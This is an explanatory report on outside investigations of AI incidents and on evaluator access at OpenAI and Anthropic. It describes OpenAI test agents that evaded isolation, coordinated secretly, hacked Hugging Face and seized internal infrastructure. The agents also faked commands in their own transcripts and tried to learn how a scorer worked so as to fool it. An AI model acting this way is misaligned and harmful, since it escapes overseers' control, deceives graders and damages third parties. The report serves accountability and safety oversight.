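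## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

For its pilot assessment, METR relied heavily on what companies told it about past incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders read the records of a serious incident for themselves. They learned a great deal about what the AI agents had done and why, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the state of the company's safeguards and how its training had contributed to the incident.

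The attack grew out of a routine test in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software, on tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. Some got onto the internet, and between 10 and 13 July about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran code on the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

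### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log AI misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

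Some of METR's questions were about the behaviour itself. METR asked which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

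Investigators need to run the same model in similar situations to find out whether an agent would have gone further, and to search the training data for similar cases to find out whether training rewarded the behaviour. METR asked for both kinds of access, along with interviews with staff and enough transcripts or working environments to reconstruct what happened. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

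### What OpenAI agreed to

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, a day after METR published its proposal. The team had three members: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had led METR's pilot, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions:

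1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

All but the last closely resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the last one, according to Wijk and colleagues. The rest of the proposal fared less well:

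| METR's proposal | Agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Models, conditions and sequence of events | In scope |
| Agents' reasoning, deception and collusion | In scope |
| Safeguards | Effectiveness out of scope |
| Whether agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Causes in training | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
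| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete by the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

This was much closer to the quick first look METR had described than to its full investigation. Hugging Face and the public needed basic facts soon, so a quick look is reasonable if a fuller one follows.

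The question OpenAI added produced a useful answer. ExploitGym's makers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But the question draws attention to a flawed test rather than to OpenAI's training and safeguards, which the excluded questions would have addressed.

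OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal software service the agents used for messages, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigators had no mandate to check the first claim. The period left out similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. It also left out the days up to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control over part of its computing infrastructure.

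Even within those dates, almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected service and erased the messages on it. For the period in between, OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant the investigators could only read what the agents had done, not test how the model would act in different circumstances. OpenAI could in principle have run a sealed copy for them, though doing so within weeks of an escape would have been risky.

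### How the sample changed the evidence

The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July for a planned two days. OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts for them and gave them a reconstruction of part of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI selected about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they received the full record of the main board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

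On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader data, saying it would take substantial time to assemble. It invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to ask how it had built the existing sample and to continue their analysis.

OpenAI had found those roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents that the search had overlooked, the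 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

This check worked because the investigators had two records to compare. If OpenAI had given them only transcripts, they would have had no good way to estimate how many were missing.

OpenAI responded by collecting a larger set and inviting the investigators back again on 15 and 16 August. This time it used a simple search, similar to what they had proposed, for agents that had interacted with the main message board during the incident. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, though for six of these they could not find the action that produced the message. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

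The new evidence changed the report substantially:

- The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word they kept seeing in messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, and usually of one that organised the work of hundreds of others.
- After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they could match most messages to their writers and readers, they could reconstruct whole projects, including experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.
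- They learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands that the agent had faked. All the cases they found were small tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

The investigators had a larger sample, more time and better methods, and all three contributed to these changes. One of their earlier searches for deception had missed the faked commands, which they discovered when they followed up on its results. But some findings, such as the count of 700 attackers, would have been impossible with the earlier sample of 285 transcripts.

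OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since staff dealing with an emergency will naturally look for records of the break-in they already know about. But such a search reflects what the company already thinks happened, and an outsider who studies only the results is likely to reach the same conclusion. If OpenAI had limited the investigators to the original two days, their report would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and they would not have known it.

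The final sample still depended on OpenAI, which supplied both records and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control over the underlying system that deleting messages was fairly feasible. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any significant way, but could not rule it out.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

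The three investigators could not read this much material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large teams with their own sub-agents. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which raised their usage limit tenfold between their first and last visits.

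GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators warned that it might have lied to them or slanted its analysis. They added that reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to collude with the agents it was studying. They noticed no specific lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

The investigators did catch GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was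 deceptive.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could read. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the output from three of them. One of the three was for agents evading security checks, which is directly relevant to the question about concealment. For that topic, the investigators used some examples from an earlier search of the smaller sample.

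The investigators thought a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and they are probably right. They spot-checked the results and read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. It would be better to also have another developer's model, or an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines, repeat the most important analyses. That model might make similar errors, but it would not be examining its own conduct. It would also have to be able to analyze material about hacking without refusing, because the investigators had run into trouble when cybersecurity filters were on, and the Sol agents that OpenAI supplied had them off.

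### Cuts, paraphrases and edits

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and conditions of their work in general terms, though it could remove any other non-public information. The permission to describe these limits was valuable because it is why readers know which questions were off limits.

OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe the cuts OpenAI made. The cuts included some details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. In their redaction summary statement, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

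The tightest limit was on quoting the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators chose which ones to keep. They paraphrased others, marking where they were unsure what the agent had meant, and left out at least one because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

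This matters because several of the seven questions depend on what the agents were thinking. Their reasoning was terse and full of private jargon, so paraphrasing it requires interpretation. Readers can check the investigators' interpretation against thirty excerpts. These are enough to see that the agents knew they were breaking rules, but not to judge how typical each line of reasoning was.

The investigators also wrote much of the report away from OpenAI's offices and could no longer check the data as they wrote. For example, they added an episode off site in which one agent pressed another to run an experiment that would almost certainly make the second agent fail its own task. They could not confirm that the second agent ran the experiment.

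OpenAI commented on three successive drafts. Its comments went beyond confidential material, and the investigators made corrections and also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." In METR's pilot, by contrast, the companies had seen the public draft only as a courtesy.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. OpenAI had read the outside investigators' drafts and drawn on their work, but the investigators did not see its report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

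OpenAI's report covers much of what the agreement had put off limits to the outside investigators. OpenAI wrote that it had rewarded models in training for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that such behaviour had become more common over training runs that contributed to the main model. It attributed the agents' improvised messaging to training with an official collaboration tool. This explanation is plausible, but no independent investigator has tested it. Such causes can be hard to establish even for the developer. When Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it could not identify a single root cause.

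OpenAI also disclosed some embarrassing facts. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service they used for messages. It made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It admitted that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages at the time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but an outside investigator would have asked who knew what and why they let the tests resume. OpenAI left those questions to a separate internal review.

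OpenAI's claims about its safeguards are harder to assess. The company said its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It had brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

The two reports disagree on the agents' motive. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the codes the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

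The difference affects what OpenAI ought to fix. Hiding the answers better would help against agents that steal them, which is a familiar problem, but agents that study a scorer to deceive it would still have a reason to attack.

The reports also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. The investigators found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI did not count those cases. OpenAI almost certainly knew about them, because it had reviewed the investigators' draft before publication.

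*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed some of OpenAI's planned fixes but complained that the company had left his main questions mostly unanswered and shown little self-reflection. Mowshowitz found METR and Redwood's report far more alarming than OpenAI's account. The difference is a good argument for allowing outside investigations, since METR and Redwood were working from OpenAI's own records.

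### Was it independent?

Critics thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why nobody from outside had examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was arguably more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Some wanted Congress to subpoena the evidence so that confidentiality agreements could not keep it hidden. METR's president discussed the incident at a Senate hearing in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

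OpenAI's control over the scope is a strong reason not to call the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could veto any question, supplied all the data and could cut any non-public fact. The findings give less reason to doubt the investigation's independence, because one that went easy on OpenAI would be unlikely to have reported that hundreds of agents knowingly joined an attack, or that none of the few that considered alerting a human did so.

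Wijk and colleagues acknowledged pressure from METR's relationships with AI companies, which had already influenced the pilot, and worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its investigation was still under way, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

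Their worry was reasonable. OpenAI had no obligation to admit them, and it invited them back twice when they said their evidence was incomplete. But protecting future investigations disadvantaged readers of this report, who cannot tell which judgement calls it affected. Air accident investigators have less reason to make this compromise, because the law gives them access whether or not the airline liked their last report.

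The arrangement also made little provision for other victims. Agents had used stolen or exposed credentials at services besides Hugging Face, and the investigators withheld the names of some third parties not yet publicly linked to the incident. The investigators had no mandate to assess whether agents had used the message board to attack unrelated targets. The terms they described cover questions, dates and redactions, and include no duty to warn another company if they found evidence that agents had broken into its systems.

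METR later investigated incidents involving Anthropic's Claude, which gives some support to the hope that other developers would follow OpenAI's example. OpenAI's practice of inviting outsiders back until their evidence was nearly complete is worth copying, but a developer could also cite this case to justify keeping the causes of an incident outside an investigation's scope.

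## METR's employee-like access at Anthropic

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR went from reading Anthropic's drafts to working in its offices, with access close to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic gave up its veto under the new arrangement but kept a right to redact. METR published its most important findings about the company in November. Anthropic had a broader right to redact that report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

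### Reviews of the risk reports

In October 2025, METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report and agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic's argument depended partly on new models being similar to earlier ones, so the company told METR how much it had increased effective computing power from one model to the next, which the public could not have checked.

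METR also interviewed key employees. Its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. METR might never have found this by reading documents, because the people who wrote them may have shared the misunderstanding. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it admitted that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

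In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

The next review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In addition, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

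According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had private material that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. All of this came from Anthropic's account of itself. METR could show that the argument was weak, but it needed the underlying data to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

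### The commitment to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Companies that promise to slow down need a way to show that they have. Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed.

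In the passage that Gyges quotes from the essay, Amodei wrote that these evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.

Three days earlier, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic was declining to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic chose to give METR access and to deny it to the institute, and neither evaluator could have insisted on it.

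Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It did not pay METR.

The clearest improvement was in the terms for publication. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged attorney-client communications and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified,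 as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

That last permission is valuable because a company now risks public criticism from its own evaluator if it redacts too much. But the "narrow" category includes model architecture, which makes it broader than the word suggests. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR had asked about architecture to help judge whether models could reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic could now redact details that support a similar judgement, and a reader would have to take METR's word on whether monitors can still see what a model is planning.

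The new terms also cover METR's own assessments of incidents. Сизов noted that since late August, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two. METR had agreed in September to investigate incidents involving Claude, so the right to publish without a veto was useful. It would be less useful to a company whose systems Claude had just broken into, because the company would want to be told that day rather than in a report weeks later.

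Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. If METR's conclusion depends on conversations and internal data, another evaluator cannot repeat the exercise unless Anthropic gives it access too.

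### Several sets of terms at once

Anthropic had some control over two METR publications that followed the October announcement. It could have vetoed the review of its misalignment section that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days later, because METR had taken on that review before the announcement. METR's November publication on its test of Claude Mythos 5.2 was a summary that Anthropic had been able to edit.

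| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment section, 20 October | Internal risk report only | Veto, and could redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment and review of automated-research section, 5 November | Private risk report, internal data, staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model and some company information | Could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text |
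| Embedded access, announced 15 October | Internal tools, systems and colleagues | No veto, and could redact only in set categories |

The terms announced in October, under which Anthropic could no longer veto METR's work, did not apply to everything METR published that autumn, though a reader could easily have assumed they did. The acceleration assessment in particular is a poor guide to how those terms will work. METR had started it two months before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in a few categories.

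### How METR measured acceleration

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

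Anthropic provided measurements from different stages of training, the computing power it used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still.)

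Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models for this assessment. Not asking was reasonable, because METR wanted to know how fast a whole series of models had improved, and Anthropic already had scores for all of them. But this meant METR was relying on Anthropic to have measured its own models properly.

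METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders who rely on public launch dates will date some models too late and miss others.

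The answer depended a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

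The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also seems to have had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The benchmark scores might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz calculates that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. They also made it less likely that one unusually good model had caused the whole increase.

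Most, but not all, of the METR team settled on a figure of about two. Their judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic later redacted.

### How much of it was due to AI

The reason Anthropic was moving faster is less clear. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Its guess was about 80%, which it called substantially uncertain.

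The interviews gave some idea of how AI might be helping. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments that would have needed a day or two of coding, but tested many more ideas now that AI could help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, even though they could see everything METR saw and more.

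In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, rightly, since it had criticised Anthropic's survey in May. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run and then find that the idea doesn't work.

The estimate covers tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. A model could improve quickly at those tasks but more slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running. If so, Anthropic's research might soon slow down again for lack of good ideas, and this would be hard to predict from benchmark scores.

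### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

Readers could see the analysis of benchmark scores, the poll results and some of what staff had said in interviews, but not METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted. This is a serious loss because whether Anthropic's research keeps accelerating depends on whether computing power, the supply of good ideas or something else becomes the limit. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can do little to check whether it looked in the right places.

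Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

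Anthropic's reason for the cuts has merit, because a detailed account of how a leading developer doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, which both Anthropic and many of its critics want to avoid. But the same reason applies to nearly everything of commercial value, so readers can't tell which cuts slowed a dangerous race and which only protected Anthropic's lead. Byrne, the chair of the parliamentary committee that asked for the full text, told White that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

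METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. This makes the redactions more harmful, since other scientists should see such evidence because they might interpret it differently. White wrote that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions, which is some reassurance that METR had not misread the data, but Anthropic is not an outsider offering a second opinion.

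Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The two positions complement each other, because legislators who learn from a voluntary report that important evidence exists at least know what to demand.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report had said about automated research, and found that the company had understated how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

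Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because although Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was fairly sure it was well short of two.

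The difference mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's figures leave it unclear whether AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly under the threshold of two, but METR's uncertainty was far larger than the gap. When an estimate is this rough and this close to the threshold, a company can always argue that it has not crossed it.

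On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing came five days after METR's reports, but the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic had its own data and its stated grounds differ from METR's point about the July models.

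METR's review did change what outsiders knew about August. It showed them that Anthropic had privately thought at the time that it might already be past a factor of two. Without the review, they would have seen the company say "not yet" in the summer and "yes" in November, and could have concluded that the situation had changed suddenly.

### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

Gyges's essay arguing that METR was not a meaningful check on Anthropic appeared on 16 September, before the new terms and the acceleration assessment. Some of its objections have held up better than others.

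Gyges's most serious objection was that METR is too close to Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rule. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some AI company staff. Gyges noted that METR had received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

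Gyges admitted he had no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR all along. The sum is also fairly small compared with the $71 million that donors committed to METR in 2026. The free tokens support METR more directly. Gyges pointed out that tokens are worth money because they are the main thing AI companies sell. In the acceleration assessment, METR used Anthropic's tokens to analyse Anthropic's data.

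METR's publications are some evidence against the charge that these ties have made it useless. In May it said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about risk, and in November that the company had understated its acceleration. Anthropic would not have welcomed either statement. The November assessment's headline finding is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei had already warned that AI was increasingly building its successors, and a company about to sell shares might not mind a report that it was improving its products twice as fast.

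But a record of published criticism can't show what METR left out or softened. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would cost little compared with METR's budget and be more convincing than METR's own disclosures.

The objection about staffing is stronger. Gyges estimated that METR had about 35 employees, few of them working on evaluations, while Anthropic had thousands. The acceleration assessment shows that a small team can do a lot with one well-chosen question and good data, but it took about eleven weeks. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify Anthropic's safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training, and six people cannot do all that for a company of Anthropic's size. They will have to choose what to look at, and will depend on employees to tell them where the problems are.

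Gyges's claim that METR could not "even *record*" what Anthropic was doing now looks too strong, since METR recorded a difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published. The essay's point about authority still holds, though. Gyges wanted Anthropic to give an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. In October, Anthropic gave METR a better right to publish, but METR still cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run and has no legal right to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

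Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. Gyges had attacked that comparison when Amodei made it in September, because bank examiners have the power of the state behind them. It would be fairer to describe METR's access as what it is, a good way of finding things out.

### What other developers have offered

Two of Amodei's main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, supported his proposal. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report of 19 October, noted that Altman had praised the idea but that OpenAI had not announced any plan to bring in evaluators of its own.

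OpenAI had let outsiders look closely at particular problems, in the Hugging Face investigation and the three-week test of its internal monitoring, but those engagements had a fixed subject and an end date. An embedded team can follow up on something unexpected that it hears from a colleague months into the work, even if the original scope didn't include it.

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is loose enough that a developer could keep it by copying Anthropic's arrangement or by giving an evaluator ten days with a finished model.

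## Proposed standards for what evaluators should receive

A developer that promises to work with external evaluators still has to decide what to show them. European guidance calls for "appropriate" access and AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, calls for "sufficient" access, but neither defines its term exactly. Several groups have tried to be more precise. The researchers among them mostly think evaluators get too little access, while the developers' industry body is more worried about revealing too much information.

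### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how long it has. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends queries and reads what comes back. With "white-box" access, it can also inspect and change the model's internal computations. "Grey-box" access lies in between. The three levels they propose are cumulative:

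| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw chain of thought, snapshots from training, a version without safety training, and the option to turn off safety filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests, and how the safety filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probability it gave each word | Tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
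| AL3 | Full access to internal computations, and direct testing of the safety filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 could suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

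Even AL1's minimum time is generous compared with recent practice. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. The scheme is less convincing on how time should differ between levels. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design their own tests, but AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time.

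The levels also cover only access to a model, and some evaluators need more than that. An evaluator with everything in AL3 could not have worked out how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer can mix levels but warn that one kind of access can't replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find through queries, even with the whole training dataset.

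### Four levels of confidence in a company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. They want auditors to look at whole companies because a favourable finding about one product can mislead. A company might guard its public model well and run a riskier one internally, or relax a filter the week after the audit.

| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor assumes |
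|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, with queries and some documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical |
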